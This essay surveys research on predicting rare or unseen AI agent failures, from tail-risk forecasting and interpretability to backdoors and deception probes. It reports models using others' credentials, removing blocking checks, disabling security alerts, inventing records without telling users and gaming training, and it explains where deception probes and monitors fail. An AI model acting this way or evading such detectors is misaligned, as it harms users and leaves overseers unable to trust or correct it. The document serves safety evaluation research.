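To infer an untested choice from a clean record, an inspector needs a class of choices that the agent treats alike. "Requests to betray a partner" is a human description, and the agent's behavior may depend on something else, such as whether anybody will be able to check its logs. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, models committed no violations in ordinary chatbot settings but did commit them in stress tests built around ambiguity, pressure to get results and the authority to act. Someone who had grouped both settings as "requests to break a rule" would have trusted the chatbot record to predict behavior in the stress tests. The paper describes the risk as depending on context rather than building up gradually, so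 the clean record would have contained no early warning.

Inspectors can gather evidence for a class by varying one feature at a time and checking whether the agent behaves the same way, as Carlsmith's developers do with fans of different football teams. Bounding the failure rate at 0.2 percent for every combination of ten yes-or-no features takes about 1.5 million clean tests. Computers can run that many, but inspectors can't simulate a feature that nobody has thought of, or one that only a real collapse would produce.

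### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Several methods get more information from a clean record by measuring how close the system came to failing. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same query differently each time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that passes an ordinary test might still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, and this probability can be measured.

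The researchers measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to shares too small to observe in the test set. With 1,000 queries, they can observe the worst 1 percent and the worst 0.1 percent, and from these they predict the worst 0.001 percent, which would turn up about once in 100,000 queries. The straight-line fit is based on extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, which shows that the tails of many distributions take the same few shapes.

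Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on queries asking Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions casting a model as an assistant in business, medicine and other fields, and measured how likely each set made the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest such probability were off by 0.05 on average, although the researchers note that these answers may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

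These test and deployment queries all came from the same generators. The method assumes this, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift. The method therefore covers a future emergency that is an extreme example of what the simulator produces, such as the worst storm in 100,000, but not one that the simulator could never have produced.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to one fixed query. The researchers adjust a model's activations to make an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and correct for how much more often it gives them than the original. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000, whereas by the rule of three, 500 clean samples from the original model would show only that the rate is below about 0.6 percent. This method would suit the engineer well if she knew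 exactly what the agent would receive tomorrow. It replaces the assumption about novelty with the assumption that she can write the query down in advance.

Wu and Hilton, working at the Alignment Research Center, studied a more ambitious problem called low probability estimation. They specified a distribution of inputs and asked how likely a small language model was to produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) on an input drawn from it. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model more than four billion times per distribution, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

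*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token that is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much the search favored them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and uses it to calculate how often the model would produce the token, without needing to find an example. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent, turning 65,000 runs into over four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, but it fails when inputs that cause the behavior are too hard to find.

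Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to handle novel inputs. An inspector could choose a distribution wide enough to give every input the system could ever meet some probability, however tiny, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophe under it. In the engineer's case, if this distribution gives tomorrow's exact input a probability a, and the estimate shows that the total probability of defection is below a, then an agent that always responds the same way to the same input cannot defect tomorrow. This is the density-ratio bound with a very small a. If each token is drawn uniformly from the roughly 48,000 in their models' vocabulary, a given 100-token description of tomorrow has a probability of about 10^−468. A distribution of realistic storm reports would give that description a much higher probability, but the smallest probability in their experiments was 10^−9.

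Later work has improved the estimates without closing that gap. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens the search methods often find no example and return an estimate of exactly zero, which an inspector could easily mistake for safety. Recombining activations avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because the parts are not independent. Their method searches among activations instead of inputs, in stages that move closer to the rare event. It usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method could still do better when underestimates counted much more, as they do for the engineer. The new method also assumes that a fitted curve describes the activations correctly. The experiments again used models with one, two and four layers.

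Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviors in full-sized systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. They generate prompts from random numbers, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate new ones near these, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behavior with a probability of about one in a thousand, so a few hundred tests can be enough. They measured only overlong and repetitive answers. Their estimates changed substantially with the way they generated the prompts, so the reference-class problem arises again in the choice of prompt generator. Given this dependence, they describe a probability as a property of the model together with its prompt distribution, useful for comparing models but not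 for predicting how often a behavior will occur in use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would reply badly after release. They later compared the forecasts with the actual rates, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

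For misbehaviors whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right 84 percent of the time. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

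Williams and colleagues found that the large errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real settings, such as tools that behaved differently, and that changes in what users asked contributed little. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is good evidence that clean behavior carries over between adjacent months of ordinary use, but the engineer's simulated power grid resembles a real regional collapse much less closely than a replayed conversation resembles a real chat.

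### Searching for failures on purpose

Inspectors can try to cause failures that are too rare to wait for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes this method and two others. OpenAI uses fixed sets of tasks, called static evals, to check for known problems such as getting around restrictions or misleading users. It also observes models during training and in real work, where it found an agent that had disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. To look for misbehavior that neither method is likely to reveal, OpenAI gives auditor agents large amounts of computing power. These agents change a task or its surroundings, observe how the model responds, and use the result to plan the next attempt.

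All three leave the engineer's question open. Static evals cover only failures that somebody has already identified. Tests can also make a model look better or worse than it is in real use, and some OpenAI models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Observation covers real situations, but only those that have occurred, and OpenAI notes that rare failures may take a long time to appear and that its monitors can miss them. OpenAI says that how well its measurements generalize to unfamiliar situations is a central research question.

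The auditor agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A single case proves that the model can do this, at least in the environment the auditor built, because an inspector can replay the situation and watch it happen.

The search still doesn't give the rate of violations in real use. Suppose an auditor makes 10,000 attempts and 40 produce a violation. The 0.4 percent measures how well the auditor searches, because the auditor kept changing the situations to make violations more likely. Importance sampling could convert the figure into a rate, but only if someone knew how likely each situation was, both in the search and in real use. An auditor agent that invents each attempt after reading the last response does not supply those probabilities. Jones and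 colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss important ones by trying the wrong kind of change.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the rule of three does not apply to attempts that are neither random nor independent. Its value as evidence depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Starting from a 0.9 probability of cooperation, the engineer needs a search that exposes more than 98 percent of the agents that would defect tomorrow, even if it never flags one that would cooperate. Researchers can measure a search's success on models with planted flaws, but those flaws may be easier to find than the one that matters. In the worst case, failed attempts give no clue about where to look next. Srivastava analyzes such a case, in which a trigger is scattered as if at random among the possible inputs. If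 it covers one input in a million, 10,000 attempts have at most a 1 percent chance of hitting it, however the auditor chooses them. Most flaws that arise in training are probably easier to find, since related inputs tend to produce related behavior, but someone who plants a trigger can try to make it hard to find.

The engineer can still use such a search to decide against the deal. She needs odds of about 500 to 1 to accept it, so one convincing example of the agent keeping the charge after a partner has delivered would be reason enough to keep her power.

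### Whether running the system at will is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a black-box model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that understanding its internals is neither. He treats an AI system as a function that always returns the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers it uses as part of the input. To trust the system is to expect it to meet a "contract" that specifies the relevant inputs, the tasks, and what counts as success. He concludes that this access is enough because anyone who can run the system on any input can measure how it does on the contract's inputs. He points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

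If the engineer could write down tomorrow's input in full, Shen would be right in the strongest sense. The engineer would need no statistics, because one run of an exact copy on that input would show what the agent will do. The statistical bounds in this section are substitutes for that run. But although the engineer can run the system on any input, she cannot know tomorrow's in advance, because it includes sensor readings from a storm that has not happened, messages that nobody has sent yet, and everything the agent will have done in the meantime.

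When samples from the contract are available, Shen calls the problem estimation and says that evaluators should prefer it. When they are not, the evaluator must infer the system's behavior from other data and tasks. His proof treats both cases together because access lets an evaluator gather evidence for either. This shows that the engineer can always collect more evidence, but not that the evidence will ever support a bound of 0.2 percent. For inference, by "sufficient" he means only that she can form a judgment, which is much weaker than a certificate.

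Practical testing can also miss unsafe behavior that unlimited testing would reveal. Srivastava shows that, if certain standard codes are as hard to break as cryptographers believe, a model can contain unsafe behavior that someone with a secret key can trigger, and no tester without the key could distinguish that model from a safe one in any practical amount of time. Nobody expects a battery agent to acquire such a backdoor by accident, but the western engineer is dealing with the eastern company's agent, and that company could have built one in.

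Shen says that reading a model's internals can save data and can help when nobody has fully specified the contract, as in the engineer's case. He doubts that it can replace trying the system, and Srivastava's mathematics gives that doubt some support. Srivastava proves that an inspector with a good enough probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, can estimate the real risk to any desired accuracy. The proof relies on a large number of samples, which the inspector may take from real use, but no such samples exist for a decision that has never happened.

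## Predicting unseen behavior from a model's internal mechanisms

Inspectors have no samples from the real decision, so they must use familiar inputs to learn which internal patterns go with defection, and then argue that those patterns will mean the same thing in the real decision.

If the partner could retaliate in every simulated emergency, an agent that keeps every agreement will behave the same in the tests as one that keeps agreements only when the partner could retaliate. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Several rules fit the training data equally well, and chance factors such as the random starting weights can determine which one a network learns. But the two agents have different weights, and an inspector who could identify a network's rule from its internals would learn something that no behavioral audit on those inputs can show.

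### Two rules for the same strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on networks small enough to train by the hundred. The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, and each had to label strings of parentheses true or false. Half of the training strings were true under both of two rules, and the other half were false under both. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closings never outnumber the openings. Both rules label (()) true and)) false, but they disagree on

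())(()

which has three of each kind but closes twice after opening only once.

The researchers trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, repeating each design with different starting weights and orders of the same data. Every network labeled at least 99 percent of ordinary test strings correctly. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings on which the counting and nesting rules disagree. Sixty-six networks labeled all of these strings true, as the counting rule does, and 28 labeled at least 90 percent false, as the nesting rule does. The rest fell in between. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data changed the share of these strings labeled true by more than 90 percentage points.

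To predict these results, the researchers examined the networks' attention heads, components that combine information from different positions in the input. For each string, a head computes how much each position contributes to its output. A position breaks the nesting condition if closings outnumber openings by that point. The researchers looked for heads that gave such positions more attention than the others, or heads that gave them less, on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. A network can label every familiar string correctly by counting, without this information, so a head that tracks it is a hint that the network has learned about nesting.

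A tracking head was a good sign that a network had learned the nesting rule. No one-layer network had a tracking head, and none learned the rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 percent of those with at least one tracking head followed the rule on most of the new strings. Of the deeper networks that followed the rule on most of the new strings, 68 percent had a tracking head.

For the engineer, 96 percent means odds of 24 to 1, but she needs about 500 to 1. The prediction is also only about how a network labels most of the new strings. Only three of the 270 networks labeled every new string as the nesting rule requires. An inspector who correctly predicted a network's rule could still be wrong about a particular string, and the engineer's decision is a single case.

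Li and colleagues also tested how well the signs predict the behavior of networks not used to fit the predictor. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that the predictor scores a random network that follows the nesting rule above a random one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor uses | New networks, designs already studied | New networks, designs not yet studied |
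|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fifteen general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only the design and training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the new networks shared their designs with networks already studied, the design alone was the best predictor, so inspecting the internals was unnecessary. When the design was new, it had almost no predictive value, while the internal signs kept some of theirs. The battery agent belongs in the last column, since nobody has trained hundreds of agents like it and watched them in a regional collapse. An AUROC doesn't determine the false pass rate by itself, but if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 that passes 95 percent of the good networks also passes about three quarters of the bad ones. Under the same assumptions, meeting the engineer's limit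 of 1.7 percent would require an AUROC of about 0.996.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," where the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with an early attention head that concentrated on the main verb were again more likely to move the main auxiliary in new sentences (AUROC 0.76).

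### Signs that are not causes

The tracking heads might carry out the nesting rule. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which means disabling a component and watching what changes. Li and colleagues made every head weight all earlier positions equally, which erases any tracking. If the heads carry out the rule, this should make the networks worse at it.

Networks became worse at nesting if, on the new strings, their heads favored the positions that break the condition. They improved if they had "sign-matching" heads, which favor whichever kind of position the string ends on. All the new strings end on a position that respects the condition, so these heads favor the positions that respect it. Networks with sign-matching heads were just as likely to follow the nesting rule, even though those heads hindered it. The researchers suggest that such heads may be side effects of learning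 the rule, or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

An inspector with only familiar strings could not have sorted the heads this way, because some heads behaved differently on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations throughout. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, erasing the attention patterns tended to make both kinds of network worse at nesting.

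The effects of ablation on familiar data also poorly predicted its effects on new data. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had substantial effects on the new strings, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.24 across networks. The researchers think that networks may contain backup components that make up for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on other inputs. So finding that disabling a component changes nothing in testing is weak evidence that the component won't matter later.

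On the new strings, eighteen of the one-layer networks ignored both rules and answered true whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Many other one-layer networks seem to have used the same shortcut for a time during training and then lost it. Most likely, it survived in these 18, and something else in the network overrode it on every familiar string. All 18 came from the runs without weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights the network doesn't need. A battery agent could likewise keep a habit from early training that no simulated emergency brings out.

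### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They found that the internal features that cause a model's answers are the most reliable predictors of its behavior on changed inputs. They tried to predict whether each of a model's answers was correct, mostly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model.

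The method starts from causal abstraction. A network is a huge system of causes and effects, and researchers test whether a much smaller one, with a few variables that people can name, describes it well enough on some task. For example, the network should complete "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to" with "Anna," the name that appears only once. The small model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Here its value is "first."

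An interchange intervention tests whether some part of the network's activations holds that variable. The researchers run the network on another sentence, in which Carla and David are at work and Carla gives something away, so that the answer is the second name. They record the activations that they think hold the variable, then rerun the network on the Anna and Ben sentence with the recorded activations in place of the originals. The network should now answer "Ben," the second name in its own sentence, if the activations hold the variable, and "David" if they hold a name instead. The researchers repeat this with thousands of sentence pairs and use a search procedure to find the part of the activations for which the small model's predictions are most often correct.

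Counterfactual simulation then uses the variable to judge an answer that nobody has checked. Suppose the network reads a sentence with Chinese names and answers with the second one. Researchers copy the activations that should hold the variable from that run into runs on familiar sentences that the network answers correctly. The score is the share of these runs in which the network now gives the second name. If the score is high, the unchecked answer agrees with the mechanism that produces correct answers and is probably right. If the results are mixed, the network probably reached its answer in some other way. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which helps when the failure in question has never happened.

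Huang and colleagues tried this on five tasks. One used the sentences about names. In the others, the model judged whether a price lay within a range, named the country a city is in, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and followed an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about the Harry Potter books. The researchers then changed details that should not affect the answer, for example by adding typos, switching currencies, translating a template or inserting a distracting option.

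Counterfactual simulation improved average AUROC on the changed inputs by 13.84 percent over earlier methods, which included trained probes and the model's probability for its own answer. It performed best in eight of the ten tests. On sentences with Chinese names, the model's own probability had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.997 for counterfactual simulation. In the city task, the model's accuracy fell as the example cities came from less familiar countries, from 89 percent with Vietnam to 72 percent with Suriname. The AUROC of the best probability score fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while that of simulation stayed at about 0.93.

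An AUROC of 0.997 would be just good enough for the engineer under the same bell-curve assumption, but it comes from the task that researchers understand best. On the examination questions, where they know little more than how the model selects an option, a distracting option lowered simulation's AUROC to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the model's own probability.

### Whether the two results conflict

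Li and colleagues try to predict which rule a network will follow on a whole class of new inputs, using only its activations on familiar ones. Huang and colleagues instead run a model on a single new input and then try to determine whether its answer is correct.

Once the sensor readings are in tomorrow, the engineer could use counterfactual simulation to check whether the agent is deciding in the usual way, but she will already have sent her power. To use the method tonight, she would need to know tomorrow's input, and if she knew that, she could run a copy of the agent instead. The method could help a party that moves last, or one that can still stop the agent between its decision and its action. Someone who must commit first can use only a prediction like the one about nesting.

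The papers also use different causal tests. Flattening all of a network's attention may damage many processes at once. An interchange intervention replaces one part of the activations with a value from another real run and checks for a specific result. A component can therefore look unimportant or harmful under the first test even when some variable inside it is important under the second.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: evidence that two things occur together, evidence that changing one changes the other, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. Weaker evidence does not establish the stronger claims. For instance, if disabling a component stops a model from refusing harmful requests, researchers have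 learned how that change affects refusal on the prompts they tried, but they have not shown that the component is the refusal mechanism or that the finding will hold for new kinds of jailbreak.

A good predictor also doesn't have to be a cause. A barometer predicts storms without causing them, because air pressure affects both its needle and the weather. It stops working if someone takes it up a mountain without resetting it. The tracking heads seem to work in a similar way, since training that produces the nesting rule tends to produce them too. That link weakened when the designs changed, and the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Knowing the causes would help an inspector judge which changes will break the link.

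Huang and colleagues also found that some early-layer activations had strong effects in interchange interventions but were poor predictors of whether the final answer was right, probably because the model computes them easily in either case. Both papers are therefore consistent with the view that causal tests on familiar data can mislead, and that a mechanism is a good predictor only if success depends on it. In the battery agent, for example, the step that detects whether the partner has delivered might work perfectly whether the agent is loyal or disloyal, so testing that step would not show which it is.

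### Explanations that hold only where researchers found them

Both methods assume that a description of a network's internals based on familiar inputs still fits on new ones. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They replaced the internal representations of transformers with simpler versions that are easier to study. The simplified networks closely matched the originals on familiar data but could diverge from them on new data, so someone relying on the simplified version could predict the wrong behavior. Friedman and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

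Later work on circuits, the subsets of a network's components that perform particular tasks, has produced mixed results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of closely related tasks in which neither task's circuit worked for the other. One pair consisted of two versions of a task of choosing the unrepeated name, one using names and the other letter labels, and the circuits failed to transfer in all three language models tested. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a more durable circuit, which makes verbs agree with their subjects. It carried over to new verbs and to most changes in the sentence, but it failed when an adverb was placed before the verb. Knowledge of grammar would not have predicted this failure, since adverbs have no bearing on agreement. Shared circuits may still be a useful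 sign of what a model can carry from one setting to another, as *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) claims.

Another approach looks for features instead of circuits. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning people can recognize. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety" and notes that this requires its findings to hold on unfamiliar inputs. Encouragingly, features learned only from text also responded to matching images, and a feature for security flaws responded both to discussion of such flaws and to actual flawed code. If that pattern held, features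 learned from writing about betrayal might respond to a real betrayal. The paper calls these observations very preliminary.

Later evidence is mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that such features classified unfamiliar images better than the original activations did. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), also about images, notes that the training objective rewards features only for reconstructing activations, which doesn't guarantee how they will behave on new data. It adds that a feature that stays inactive on unfamiliar inputs may be correctly excluding them or may be unreliable. An inspector who saw no activity in a "betrayal" feature would face the same ambiguity. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which a feature that controlled a model's behavior on one set of data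 failed to do so on another.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of known concepts, which come closest to the engineer's case. The agent may have met a partner who has delivered, a partner who cannot retaliate, and a regional emergency, but never all three at once. In the paper's toy example, the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination, even when researchers supplied the correct features during training. Probes also failed, because when a network packs more concepts into its activations than it has dimensions, a probe that works on familiar combinations can fail on new ones. A slower method that finds the best combination of features separately for each input succeeded.

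*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that if the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features, what a system learned in training carries over to any new situation that matches the training data on those features, however different everything else is. The same idea would make the engineer's audit much more powerful. Suppose inspectors could show that the agent's choice depends on just three yes-or-no features, and they tested the eight combinations equally often. Then one test in eight would match tomorrow's situation on all three features, and about 12,000 tests without a defection would bound the probability of defection at 0.2 percent, however unusual the storm was in other respects.

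The hard part is showing that nothing else affects the choice. An inspector could remove the information about retaliation from the agent's activations, find no change across thousands of simulations, and conclude that the agent doesn't use it. But the ablations on parentheses show that a component that matters little on familiar inputs can matter a great deal on new ones. Testing alone also can't separate two features that always occur together in the tests. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetized and only a magnet would reveal the difference.

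### Larger models and choices with something to gain

Parentheses and name puzzles are far simpler than a grid emergency. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note that much of this research uses small models and simplified tasks. They also note that many studies of language models examine only the prediction of the next word or part of a word, whereas models in real use write at length. An agent that negotiates overnight may make thousands of such predictions in reaching its choice.

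*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest to test stronger systems on harder problems. Contestants receive a mathematical olympiad problem and a model that solves it, and they must predict whether the model will also solve variants produced by controlled changes to the problem. They can use the model's internals. The contest tests for underspecification, since a model that has found a general method and one that relies on a shortcut may give the same answer to the original problem. The organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, in a setting where guessing would be right half the time. A probe was right 58 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so it was barely distinguishable from guessing. A method that uses the model's internal signs of confidence while it reasons was right 69 percent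 of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. These results are baselines for contestants to beat, and they are far from the 0.997 that counterfactual simulation reached on names.

These studies predict which rule a network follows or whether its answer is correct, not whether it will choose loyalty over gain, so their results do not carry over directly to the battery agent. A wrong answer usually means that something in the mechanism failed. But an agent that keeps the charge may have understood the agreement, registered that the power arrived, and correctly worked out that nobody can retaliate, in which case an inspector checking its variables for accuracy would find no errors.

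The Harry Potter task is the closest comparison, because the model can produce the answer but must withhold it. Its mechanism includes a variable for whether to refuse, and a battery agent might have a similar one for whether to honor an agreement. But the model had nothing to gain by disobeying, and its lapses occurred in ordinary use, where researchers could collect them. Probes for deception target bad intent more directly, but they have the same transfer problem. To apply counterfactual simulation to the agent, inspectors would first need a small causal model of how it decides to keep agreements, tested on cases where breaking one would benefit the agent. They may have no such cases, or only cases that the agent can recognize as simulations.

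### Whether a complex system allows a shortcut

A more basic objection is that inspecting a system cannot replace running it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum essay, bases this on computational irreducibility, a property of systems whose future nobody can calculate faster than the system itself produces it. Astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists often cannot do the same for an ecosystem because too many local interactions affect the result. The essay argues that a highly capable AI acting in a complex environment would probably be like the ecosystem, so the best way to predict its behavior would be to run it in that exact environment rather than read its circuits.

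Several people replied that nobody needs to predict everything. One commenter cited AlphaZero, a chess program that beats every human player. No one can say which moves it will make without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can say that it will win. Another pointed out that people predict each other quite well from goals and habits, without simulating a brain. The essay's author agreed that such coarse predictions can be useful, but doubted that the goals could be extracted from internal data, since the necessary assumptions might not hold in a new environment.

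The engineer needs to predict only whether the agent will discharge the battery. That is easier than predicting its every action, but a question with two possible answers can still be hard. The essay's example of a predictable ecosystem is a forest, where ecologists can estimate the overall mix of species but not which tree will fill a particular gap. The mix is predictable because it averages over many events, but the engineer needs to predict a single event, like which tree will fill one gap.

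AlphaZero's victory is predictable because the program plays well in almost any position, so it will win however the game unfolds. Her hope has to rest on the same kind of reason. If the agent's commitment to agreements outweighs everything it could gain by breaking one, the details of the storm will not matter. If the two are nearly balanced, a single sensor reading might decide the outcome, and the irreducibility objection would apply in full. Inspectors can look for this difference by varying the details of a simulated emergency and measuring both which choice the agent makes and how close it comes to the opposite one. A wide margin across thousands of simulations would count against the objection, provided the agent faces no stronger pressure tomorrow than it did in the simulations.

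Running the agent in the exact environment, as the essay recommends, would give a better answer, but the engineer can do that only by sending the power and waiting. The alternative, as another reply points out, is to convince the AI that a fake opportunity is real, which is hard.

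## Detecting deception or bad intent on unfamiliar inputs

The western engineer can observe the agent making its promise before she sends her power, but she cannot see its choice. If the agent already plans to keep the charge, the promise is a lie, and a method that detects lies from a model's activations might catch it before she commits. This would not catch an agent that promises sincerely tonight and changes its mind tomorrow. The promise is also unfamiliar, because nobody has recorded this agent lying about a regional collapse. A detector can help her only if what it learned from other lies applies to this one.

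### From training pairs to a threshold

The usual detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and puts the sum z through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, z is 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. Real probes do the same calculation with thousands of activations.

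Researchers fit the weights to examples labeled honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make these examples, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest person, then feed it a simple statement, such as one about the size of blue whales, as if the model had written it. They repeat this with the same statement after telling the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. Each time, they average the activations over all but the last five tokens, which would reveal whether the statement is true. The statement's words are identical in both cases, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

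To turn scores into decisions, researchers usually choose a threshold that only 1 percent of ordinary, harmless answers exceed. A probe with a high AUROC can still do badly at this threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that ranked one kind of lie well but flagged none of those lies at this threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at such a threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2 percent after correcting it. If that figure applied to the battery agent, about 27 percent of lying agents would pass, and a pass would raise the engineer's probability of cooperation from 0.9 to about 0.971. With the original 96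 percent, a pass would raise it to about 0.996, still below the 0.998 she needs.

### Learning the style instead of the intent

A probe can use anything that differs between its two sets of examples. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained each probe on 1,200 examples, but the largest model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, has 5,376 activations per token in each layer. With more activations than examples, some weighted sum of the activations will almost always separate the two sets, even if the labels are random. Many sets of weights therefore fit the examples, and most may have little to do with intent.

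In Kumar's data, the models gave the right answer despite an instruction to lie in 29 to 41 percent of the examples labeled deceptive. The probes scored these cases as highly as the successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both groups. They had evidently learned to recognize that the model was under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it lied. That could still be useful to an inspector who wants to detect intent, but an agent with its own reasons to lie would have no such instruction.

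Natarajan and colleagues found the opposite error. They had a model play a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

Kumar tested probes on unfamiliar styles by having models answer in eight manners, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.993 on ordinary answers but averaged 0.485 on the eight styles, no better than chance. On the 4-billion-parameter model the average was 0.759, possibly because smaller models follow style instructions less faithfully. When trained on four of the styles and tested on the other four, probes averaged 0.979 on the smaller model and 0.983 on the larger one.

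The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the second experiment also used a different layer of the larger model. At that layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the four new ones, well above chance. Training on varied styles therefore added a useful gain of about 0.06.

### New kinds of deception

Changing the kind of deception reduced detection performance more. The table gives Kumar's AUROCs for the largest model. "Instructed lies" are false answers to factual questions, "role-play" is the model speaking as a deceptive character, and "contradicted beliefs" are answers from the MASK honesty benchmark that conflict with what the model seems to believe.

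| Probe trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

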